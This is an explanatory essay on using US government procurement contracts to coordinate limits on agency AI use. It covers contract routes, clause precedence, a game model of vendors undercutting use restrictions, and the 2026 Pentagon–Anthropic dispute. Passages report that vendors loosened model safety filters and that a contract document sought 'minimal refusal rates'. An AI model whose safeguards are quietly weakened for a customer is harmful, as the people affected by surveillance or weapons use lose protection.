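# Government Procurement as a Way to Coordinate Limits on AI Use

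## How can a purchase contract limit what a government does with AI?

Government procurement is public agencies buying goods and services from private suppliers. In the United States it now covers large AI models, which agencies license from a small number of competing companies. In 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). Civilian agencies also buy AI models, often through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices and terms for the rest of the government. In October 2026 a GSA deal gave federal agencies a 40% discount on usage of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Wilkinson's *GSA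 expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

A purchase contract sets what the supplier delivers and what the buyer pays, and it can also limit what the buyer does with the product. In a contract for an AI system, a use restriction forbids or sets conditions on certain uses by the customer, such as domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Such terms are ordinary in procurement law, though the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic made them look unusual. Contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, Tillipman points out, and how far they can go depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and what the two sides negotiate.

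A use restriction in a contract binds only the parties who signed it, as Tillipman (2026) stresses in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, so an agency that dislikes one company's restrictions can look for another company. A law can apply much more broadly because it can bind every agency, whoever the supplier is.

### Where a restriction can sit

The most visible limits are in the text of the contract. OpenAI, for example, announced in March 2026 that its Pentagon agreement would bar the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Once both parties have signed such terms, neither can ordinarily change them alone.

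A restriction can also appear in the vendor's usage policy, the rules a company publishes for all its customers. A contract can give that policy legal force by naming it, without reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference. Federal contracts often incorporate outside documents this way. AT&T's *EIS Section I Contract Clauses*, from a federal telecommunications contract, adopts standard clauses "with the same force and effect as if they were given in full text". AI companies do the same with their own rules. The consumer terms of the company behind the Grok chatbot, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), bind the user to a separate acceptable use policy and reserve the company's right to modify the terms. Government customers sign different terms, but the same weakness exists wherever a contract points to a policy that the vendor can edit. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*,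 a guide for corporate buyers, notes that providers can change policies unilaterally at any time, while a contract change needs both parties. A vendor that wants a government's business can therefore loosen its policy as easily as tighten it.

The last place to set limits is in the technology itself. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), and keep the model on its own cloud servers so that the customer never has a copy to run elsewhere. OpenAI described its Pentagon deployment as cloud-only, with classifiers that the company runs and updates and with its own security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman thinks such technical controls may be the most meaningful protection available, because a technical block takes effect at the moment of use, while a contract remedy comes months or years later.

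Outsiders often cannot tell which of these does most to limit the government. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi admits that no outsider knows how much of the protection in Anthropic's original Pentagon arrangement came from the contract.

The contract text, the usage policy and the software can set conflicting limits. If the contract text and the usage policy conflict, a ranking of documents (explained below) usually determines which one controls. A conflict between the contract and the software is harder to resolve. OpenAI's agreement permits use "for all lawful purposes", yet the company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the contract may entitle the agency to an answer, but the agency still doesn't get one and can only complain. Which term controls depends on language that OpenAI had not published when Tillipman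 wrote.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this wording as aimed at technical guardrails as well as contract terms. A draft clause for civilian agencies, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said an AI system could not refuse to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. On a plain reading, the vendor would have had to switch off an external filter but might have been able to keep a refusal trained into the model. GSA has since replaced that draft.

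### How the US government buys AI

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook. The FAR and its agency supplements contain hundreds of standard clauses, which a contracting officer must or may insert word for word in every contract of a given kind. Some purchasing routes leave more room than others to bargain over these clauses, and some bypass them. The table draws on Tillipman's survey of the routes in Washington Technology and, for integrators, on her later article.

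| Route | Where the terms on use come from | Standard clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The vendor's usual license and usage policy | Yes, but the FAR discourages terms foreign to the market |
| GSA schedule order | A master contract between GSA and the vendor | Yes, in the master contract; ordering agencies inherit them |
| Negotiated purchase (FAR Part 15) | Bargaining between agency and vendor | Yes, alongside tailored terms |
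| Other transaction agreement | Bargaining, with no default text | None unless the parties adopt them |
| Purchase through an integrator or reseller | Two contracts: agency with integrator, integrator with developer | In the agency's contract; the developer sees them only if the integrator passes them on |

Agencies most commonly buy AI through commercial purchasing. Part 12 is meant to let them buy what ordinary customers buy, on the same terms. A company selling this way does not have to give the government broader rights than it gives other customers. The agency may ask for broader rights, but it often has to pay for them. The vendor's usage policy is therefore the starting point, even if the vendor makes no special demand. Many agencies add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an existing software agreement instead of buying it separately, and changing the AI terms would mean reopening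 the whole agreement.

Under its schedule program, GSA signs a master contract with each vendor, and agencies then place orders under it with little power to change the baseline terms. The law firm Wiley observes in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that these master contracts typically include the vendor's standard commercial license. But GSA can also amend the master contracts in bulk, which makes the schedule the most obvious place for a common clause, since one change would apply to many later orders.

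Part 15 gives an agency the most freedom under the FAR to write its own terms about use, data and oversight. It is also slow, and agencies that want AI quickly tend to avoid it.

Other transaction agreements are not subject to the FAR. Congress allows them for research, prototypes and some production, and the Pentagon used them for its four 2025 awards. This freedom lets agencies obtain broad rights and lets companies add restrictions. AI companies appear to like the arrangement. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and concluded, in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, that they favor flexible, negotiated deals over fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations. Restrictions are harder to standardize, however, because some of the most consequential military AI deals have used these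 agreements, which have the least standard text. Uniform wording is still possible, but the department's leadership has to order it because the FAR does not supply it. Hegseth did this in his January memo, which gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services.

Public buyers outside the United States also choose between accepting a vendor's terms and writing their own. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers in any country, advises buyers of off-the-shelf products to check the vendor's standard license for gaps, and buyers of custom products to write their requirements into the contract. It also points to model AI clauses from the European Union and Australia.

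### Which words win, and how far down they reach

A federal contract consists of documents that different people wrote at different times, and they often contradict one another. An order-of-precedence term ranks them. GSA (2018) adopted a ranking for its own commercial contracts that puts software license agreements fourth. The "schedule of supplies/services", which lists what the agency is buying and is different from the GSA schedule, ranks first. A separate paragraph makes certain license terms unenforceable against the government regardless of the ranking.

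The general FAR version is less clear. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in 2021 that it was "not clear on prevailing terms" and might let a supplier's agreement override the contract in places. Drafters can remove this uncertainty with one sentence. GSA's drafts of its AI clause made the clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, which gave it precedence over the vendor's entire license, including the usage policy.

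The ranking of terms in a contract binds only the parties to it, and an AI purchase often involves another company that never signed. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through its GSA schedule. The tool sends text to a large developer's model through a programming interface. The company accepted the developer's terms for that interface with a click and had no chance to negotiate them.

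Suppose the developer's usage policy forbids profiling individuals, and the VA wants to use the tool for a lawful form of profiling. If the VA's contract addresses profiling only through the company's license, and that license repeats the developer's policy, the restriction holds. If the contract also has an any-lawful-use term that takes precedence over the license, that term overrides the license's restriction. The company is still bound by its agreement with the developer, because the developer never agreed to anything with the VA. The company has then promised the VA a use that the developer prohibits, and it will break one contract or the other.

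The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which the government requires the main contractor to include in its agreements with subcontractors and suppliers so that they take on the same obligation. This works when the main contractor has more bargaining power than those firms. In AI it often has less, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Most firms that sell AI to agencies integrate or use another company's model, and they lack the leverage to make the developer comply. The Coalition has an interest in lighter obligations, but the VA example supports it on this point, since a company cannot add a clause to an agreement that it had to either accept unread or do without.

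A restriction on the government raises a different difficulty. If the VA's contract with the small company forbids profiling, the VA owes that promise to the small company, which may not want to police its own customer. The developer may care much more, but it has no contract with the VA to enforce. Flow-down passes the government's demands to suppliers but does not by itself give them any rights against the government. The same problem can arise with large contractors. Anthropic's Claude reached classified military networks partly through a system run by the contractor Palantir, and Tillipman notes that in such cases a separate agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern how the military uses the model.

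### Limits on the buyer and duties on the vendor

The two versions of the VA clause differ in whom they restrain, and any contract term can be classified the same way. A limit on the buyer restricts what the government may do with the system, while a duty on the vendor requires the company to act, for example by protecting data or reporting changes to a model. Both can concern safety, and they are easily confused in news coverage of "AI safeguards in government contracts."

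Nearly all standard clauses impose duties on the vendor. For example, the clauses that the defense supplement to the FAR prescribes for commercial purchases, as reproduced by FindLaw, include one on gratuities, meaning gifts from contractors to officials. The final GSA AI clause, which took effect in October 2026, also imposes duties on the vendor. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), and must give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Notice of weaker guardrails is useful to an agency, but it doesn't limit how the agency uses the model.

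The imbalance exists because the government writes the standard clauses to protect itself, but a contract could also bind the government. In GSA's March draft, the government made a small promise not to disclose a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law required it. The June draft came closer to a limit on use. It confined the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. But agencies define the scope of what they order, so they decide how strict such a limit is.

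The proposal examined here would use a standard clause to limit the buyer, which such clauses have rarely done. The government would write one limit, such as a ban on using the system for domestic mass surveillance, and insert it in identical words in every AI contract of a given kind. The clause would override all conflicting documents and cover purchases through resellers. No vendor could then win a contract by offering to drop the restriction, because the agency would have no power to accept the offer. A standard clause can also do the opposite, granting every agency "any lawful" use and overriding vendors' restrictions, as GSA's March draft would have done for civilian purchases and as Hegseth's memo directed for military ones. That would also stop companies from competing on contractual restrictions, because it would remove them all. Under a common limit, a cautious vendor could still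 add stricter terms of its own, whereas a common any-lawful-use clause would rule out any restriction beyond existing law.

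## Why would AI vendors undercut one another on use restrictions?

Undercutting means winning a contract by offering weaker use restrictions than a rival. A company can dislike doing this and still profit from it.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, compete for government contracts worth a total of 100. Their models are equally good and cost the same, and the agency prefers fewer restrictions. If both offer the same terms, they split the contracts evenly. Selling without restrictions reduces a company's payoff by 30 because of damaged reputation, departing staff and the discomfort of acting against its principles. These numbers are invented. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

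| | B keeps restrictions | B drops restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restrictions** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **A drops restrictions** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

If B keeps its restrictions, A earns 50 by keeping its own and 70 by dropping them (100 minus the 30 that dropping them costs). If B drops its restrictions, A earns nothing by keeping its own and 20 by dropping them (50 minus 30). Either way, A earns 20 more by dropping them. B faces the same choice, so both drop their restrictions and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 50 each by keeping them. More generally, a company gains by dropping its restrictions whenever doing so costs it less than 50, the value of the business at stake.

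This way of thinking about AI companies goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper on the race to develop AI by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI. A company that spends less on safety testing can release its system sooner, so its rivals cut their own testing to keep up, and they all finish in roughly the same order with riskier products. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, but each company expects to gain by defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) uses the same framing. In procurement, companies compete for contracts and give up use restrictions to win them.

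### Would it help to know what the rival will do?

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs in the table, and the fifth is trust, each company's confidence that its rival will cooperate. Trust makes no difference in this example. If A believes that B will keep its restrictions with probability *p*, keeping its own is worth 50*p* to A, and dropping them is worth 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 50*p* + 20, which is 20 more whatever the value of *p*.

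In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter accusing the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wrote that the strategy would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Under the payoffs above, they would be mistaken, because A gains by dropping its restrictions even when it is certain that B will keep its own.

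They would be right if dropping restrictions alone cost a company more than dropping them together. Suppose it costs 55 to be the only company without restrictions and 30 if neither company has them. A would then earn 45 by dropping its restrictions alone, less than the 50 it earns when both companies keep theirs. A would still drop its restrictions if B did. Each company would want to match the other, so reliable information about what the other was doing could lead both to keep their restrictions.

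There is some evidence that companies face less backlash for signing as more of them sign. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and promised to renegotiate parts of it. An open letter from Google and OpenAI staff drew nearly 900 signatures (Fortune, 2026). Google's deal, about two months later, drew around a thousand signatures but less outside attention, and its management did not change course. In 2018, a staff revolt had made Google abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Nolan attributes the different outcome partly to layoffs and to Google's closing of internal mailing lists. Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which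 had all accepted similar terms.

Repeated dealings can also support restraint. Suppose the companies meet in contract after contract, and restraint ends for good once one company drops its restrictions. That company earns 70 now and 20 each time afterwards, whereas each company earns 50 every time if both keep their restrictions. Keeping them is worthwhile as long as each company values the next contract at least 40% as much as the present one. That is a modest requirement, but each company must also be able to see what its rival signed. Making the understanding explicit also raises a legal worry. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that AI companies fear that cooperating on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny.

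### Changing the rules

A standard clause that fixes the same restrictions for every vendor leaves only the top left cell of the table, where each company earns 50. The companies still compete on price and quality. Askell and colleagues similarly explain that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard to a level that most people accept.

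A clause that removes restrictions for everyone leaves only the bottom right cell, where each company gets 20. The clause doesn't change the outcome for these two companies, because undercutting would have led them there anyway, but it matters more to a company with stronger objections.

A company for which dropping its restrictions costs 60 would earn 40 by dropping them alone and lose 10 by dropping them alongside its rival, so it never drops them. Two such companies would both keep their restrictions without any clause. But if the rival's cost is 30, the rival drops its restrictions, takes the whole market and earns 70, while the cautious company earns nothing and leaves. An any-lawful-use clause would shut the cautious company out even if its rival were just as cautious.

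One company with few objections is enough to set the terms for the others, because the agency can compare every other offer with that company's. Altman told OpenAI's staff in March 2026 that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively say to the government, "We'll do whatever you want". Tillipman and Business Today (2026) both quote the remark. According to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), xAI had by then accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, ahead of OpenAI and Google.

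The pressure to loosen restrictions depends on how easily the agency can switch vendors. xAI's Grok was not seen as a full replacement for Claude, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). A company whose model is much better can keep its restrictions as long as the agency values the extra quality more than the freedom a rival would allow. This becomes harder as rival models catch up.

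Adding vendors gives each one a stronger incentive to drop its restrictions first. With four equal companies, each earns 25 if all keep their restrictions, while the first to drop them earns 70 if doing so costs it 30. Even a company with a cost of 60 would gain by going first, since it would earn 40. But if the other three have already dropped their restrictions, a company with a cost of 30 would keep its own, because following them would win it only a quarter of the business and leave it with a loss of 5.

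The buyer can also penalize a company for refusing its terms, beyond denying it the contract. Nolan recounts that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department labeled it a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. A district judge struck down the blacklisting in August 2026, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), but in September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Suppose refusal costs a company 40. The company with a cost of 60 would then lose 40 by refusing and only 10 by dropping its restrictions, so it drops them. A penalty can thus make a company accept terms it would have refused under competition alone. Google's defenders could likewise argue that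 refusing might have exposed it to serious legal and business risks.

### What a restrictive clause needs in order to work

The clause has to cover every vendor whose product the agency could realistically use. If it binds only A, B can take all the business. A is then worse off than with no clause, because it can no longer drop its restrictions and earn 20.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest gap to close. Putting the clause in every contract for hosting or integrating a model would cover many purchases of open models, but an agency that ran a downloaded model on its own machines, with its own staff, might have no vendor to sign it. Keeping open models out of government would close the gap, but suppliers would resist. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to GSA's revised AI clause, and one complaint was that it might exclude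 open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The agency also cannot be free to waive the clause secretly. A private waiver for B makes the payoff of 70 available again, and A may drop its own restrictions merely because it suspects that B has one. The Pentagon's record on disclosure gives A reason for suspicion. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with AI companies stayed hidden until The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Publishing each waiver before it took effect would remove much of the advantage of seeking one. A most-favored-terms clause could also extend a waiver granted to any vendor to all of them.

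Even a clause with full coverage and no waivers can fail if companies compete in other ways, such as signing a side letter, building a special version of the model, or loosening the filters that enforce a restriction. The Pentagon has shown interest in special versions and looser filters. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one contract document sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

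The Google deal is clearer evidence. Google and OpenAI both say they oppose the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it controls its own. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that Google would have to remove safeguards that blocked a lawful use. Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other provisions might weaken its assurances. On the published terms, Google was offering the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI was.

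Loosening a filter instead of openly dropping restrictions would probably be common, because customers and staff are less likely to notice a change to a filter than a change to a published policy. If a company loses 10 by loosening the filter, its net gain is 40, compared with 20 when it dropped its restrictions openly. The clause would therefore have to cover model versions, filters and settings as well as contract text.

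### Is undercutting just ordinary bargaining?

So far the example shows only that undercutting hurts the vendors. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem among companies, but one that mostly benefits consumers. A use restriction resembles a high price because it makes the product worth less to the buyer. If competition removes the restriction, a public agency gets more for its money.

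Procurement law fits this reading because it leaves many use restrictions to negotiation. Even the judge who struck down Anthropic's blacklisting left the Pentagon free to reject the company's terms and buy elsewhere, according to Popular AI. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a supplier, and that such decisions belonged to the military, not to Silicon Valley executives. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for those decisions.

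The vendors may not be worse off if they both drop their restrictions. The example assumes that total sales stay at 100 either way, but agencies might buy much more from companies that impose no restrictions. If unrestricted sales came to more than 160, two companies that both dropped their restrictions would earn over 50 each and would have no reason to want a clause. In some models of AI races, companies likewise earn more when neither holds back. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies earn 2.0 each per round if both choose unsafe development, and 1.0 each if both choose safety. The downside of unsafe development comes later, as accumulated risk.

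A price war is a poor comparison when the harm falls on people outside the deal. Shoppers benefit from a price war because they pay less, but a person whom an agency profiles with AI is neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues note that competition does not lead to the best result for society when production harms outsiders. A restrictive clause saves the two vendors 60 between them, deprives the agency of whatever the forbidden uses were worth, and spares outsiders the harm. The vendors' savings are a weak reason for the public to want such a clause, so the case for it rests mostly on preventing harm to outsiders.

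A defender of ordinary bargaining can answer that legislatures exist to weigh such harms and have chosen to allow the uses that are lawful. This argument is less convincing where the law has not caught up. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. That is hard to treat as a use Congress considered and approved. The argument is more convincing for restrictions that reflect only a vendor's caution or taste.

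### Why would the buyer write the clause?

The main difficulty with the proposal is that it relies on the agency to write a restrictive clause, but the agency gains when vendors undercut one another. It gets wider use of the system and bears neither the vendors' costs nor most of the harm to outsiders.

Agencies can standardize AI terms. GSA issued its AI clause as a deviation from the procurement regulations so that contracting officers could use it before formal rulemaking, as Will reported. In October 2026, the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). But agencies have lacked a reason to standardize limits on their own use of AI, though several could arise.

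Legal risk is one reason an agency may prefer a uniform limit to letting each office judge for itself, if the agency expects to lose in court. This incentive is weakest for uses that are disturbing but probably lawful, such as AI analysis of purchased data.

Buyers have a selfish reason to accept limits on unreliable systems, since a commander has no use for a weapon that picks the wrong target. A source told Axios that companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations. A Google DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously to Nolan, warned that the company's general-purpose models had not been specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. An agency might accept a limit for this reason and expect to lift it once the models improved.

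An agency may also worry about losing suppliers. If an any-lawful-use clause drives out the more cautious of two vendors, the other can charge more. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be hugely disruptive. A standard clause restricting use could also put vendors off, because Bowne found that AI firms prefer negotiated terms. But it should trouble them less than most standard clauses, because it limits the buyer and requires little of the vendor.

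Suppliers have the most influence when many of them object together, since a single company that objects to a contract is easier to replace. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), GSA incorporated some of the public comments on its AI clause, and some commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

The legislature can require the agency to use the clause. Congress was far from passing limits on military AI in late April 2026, Axios reported, though advocates hoped to add some to that year's defense policy bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" to give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action. A Congress willing to require such a clause could also ban the use directly. The clause would then add a contractual promise to each vendor on top of the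 legal ban.

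## What happened when the Pentagon bargained with AI companies one by one?

In July 2025 four AI companies had much the same deal with the Pentagon. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department had chosen Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security missions. The four companies' contracts, which The Intercept later obtained through a court case, contain many of the same promises. According to Biddle, the companies would supply their best models, forecast the risks of future ones and join simulated exercises, while the military would share plans and test data. None of the four objected to military work as such. By May 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI's parent company had agreements to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department had excluded Anthropic, the first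 company to have its models there.

### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

Much of the public record of these talks comes from a lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that neither side disputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat those two limits as a security problem while they were in force, and gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance during that period after vetting it for 18 months.

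In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the first objection, but they strengthen the second unless the law changes.

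Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 turned the demand on Anthropic into a general instruction with a 180-day deadline, which passed on July 8. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a standard contract clause with any-lawful-use wording since the memo. It got its terms through separate deals, so each company's answer affected the Pentagon's bargaining position with the others.

In February, while officials were also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over classified work, one of them acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for the other talks. That supports the charge in an open letter by Google and OpenAI employees that the government was dividing the companies.

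Hegseth made the same point to Anthropic directly at a meeting on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

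Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

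### What did the rivals accept?

xAI had already agreed to all lawful use at every classification level. OpenAI settled its terms in the last two days of the ultimatum. On the evening of February 26 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was seeking a classified deal that excluded surveillance in the United States and autonomous weapons without human approval, according to Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*. The next morning he said on television that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. The company reached its agreement with the Pentagon that same day.

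| Company | When (2026) | Terms on use | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By February | All lawful use at any classification level | An official and another source, speaking to Axios |
| OpenAI | February 27, with additions on March 2 | All lawful purposes, with wording on surveillance and weapons | Excerpts that OpenAI published and a partly redacted amendment |
| Google | Late April | Lawful use, with safety settings that Google adjusts on request | Press accounts |
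| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, Oracle | May | "Lawful operational use" | The Pentagon's announcement |

Only part of the contract text is public. The OpenAI amendment that Biddle obtained, dated February 27, provides for company engineers to work alongside military units. It also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted in full. The xAI and Google documents released so far contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies asked for less, because The Intercept is still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

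The disputed OpenAI amendment called for "minimal refusal rates." Biddle reports that both sides signed a paper on February 6 accepting an expanded version of it. If that version included the phrase, OpenAI would have made a concession three weeks before Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase, and the Pentagon backs that denial.

By February, Axios reported, all three rivals had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. This was a small concession, since one source said people there would use the models to make slides, not to build autonomous weapons. The choice was harder for classified work, where the models might really be used for surveillance and targeting.

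By May the Pentagon had plenty of suppliers for that work. The German broadcaster DW counted seven companies in the new classified-network agreements, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle and presumed that the others had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. That may be wrong, because one of the companies, which Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* does not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Agreements described in similar public wording can therefore have different private terms, and a company deciding what to demand cannot easily find out what its rivals got.

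### How did OpenAI's wording differ from what Anthropic wanted?

Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even where the law allowed them. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) instead permit "all lawful purposes" and then describe limits that mostly refer back to the law.

The difference is clearest for weapons. OpenAI's system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy requires human control for a weapon, this restriction does not apply. It is also weaker than the goal Altman had described to his staff a day earlier, which was to exclude autonomous weapons without human approval.

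OpenAI has two answers. It says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. But in the published excerpts, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the only policy cited by the date of a particular version. OpenAI's better answer relies on the deal covering only models that run in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. The deal would protect against such weapons as long as that remains true and the deployment stays in the cloud.

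On surveillance, OpenAI ended up much closer to Anthropic's position. The first version of its contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. The Intercept (2026) reported that, after widespread criticism, Altman said the company had quickly negotiated stricter terms. The March 2 additions forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. Agencies can probably buy and analyze such data lawfully, so the contract seems stricter than the law on this point. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services.

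Two gaps remain. The new prohibition opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, although the sentence on purchased data suggests otherwise. The additions also cover only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a ban on intentional surveillance would not cover.

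OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible if technical controls count as guardrails, since OpenAI runs its own filters and has cleared staff involved. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Those limits were broader than OpenAI's, at least on weapons, but OpenAI had more control over the system. That control does not settle whether anyone could enforce OpenAI's written terms.

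### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth, arguing the Pentagon's side, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that such decisions belonged to the commander in chief and the American people. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* also argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, as the institute did in a court brief supporting the government. The response adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

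Officials also said they did not want the uses Anthropic feared. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael told CBS News that law and policy already barred both, and that at some point people had to trust the military.

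If that is so, the two prohibitions should hardly have constrained the Pentagon. The best reply is that somebody has to interpret them, and a commander may be sure that an operation is lawful without knowing whether a supplier would call it "mass surveillance". Jerry McGinn, a procurement expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Bond and Brumfiel that contractors don't usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products, because the two sides would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract. Tillipman, by contrast, considers restrictions on government customers routine. McGinn and Tillipman may have different products in mind, since software licenses commonly limit use, but suppliers limit military operations much less often.

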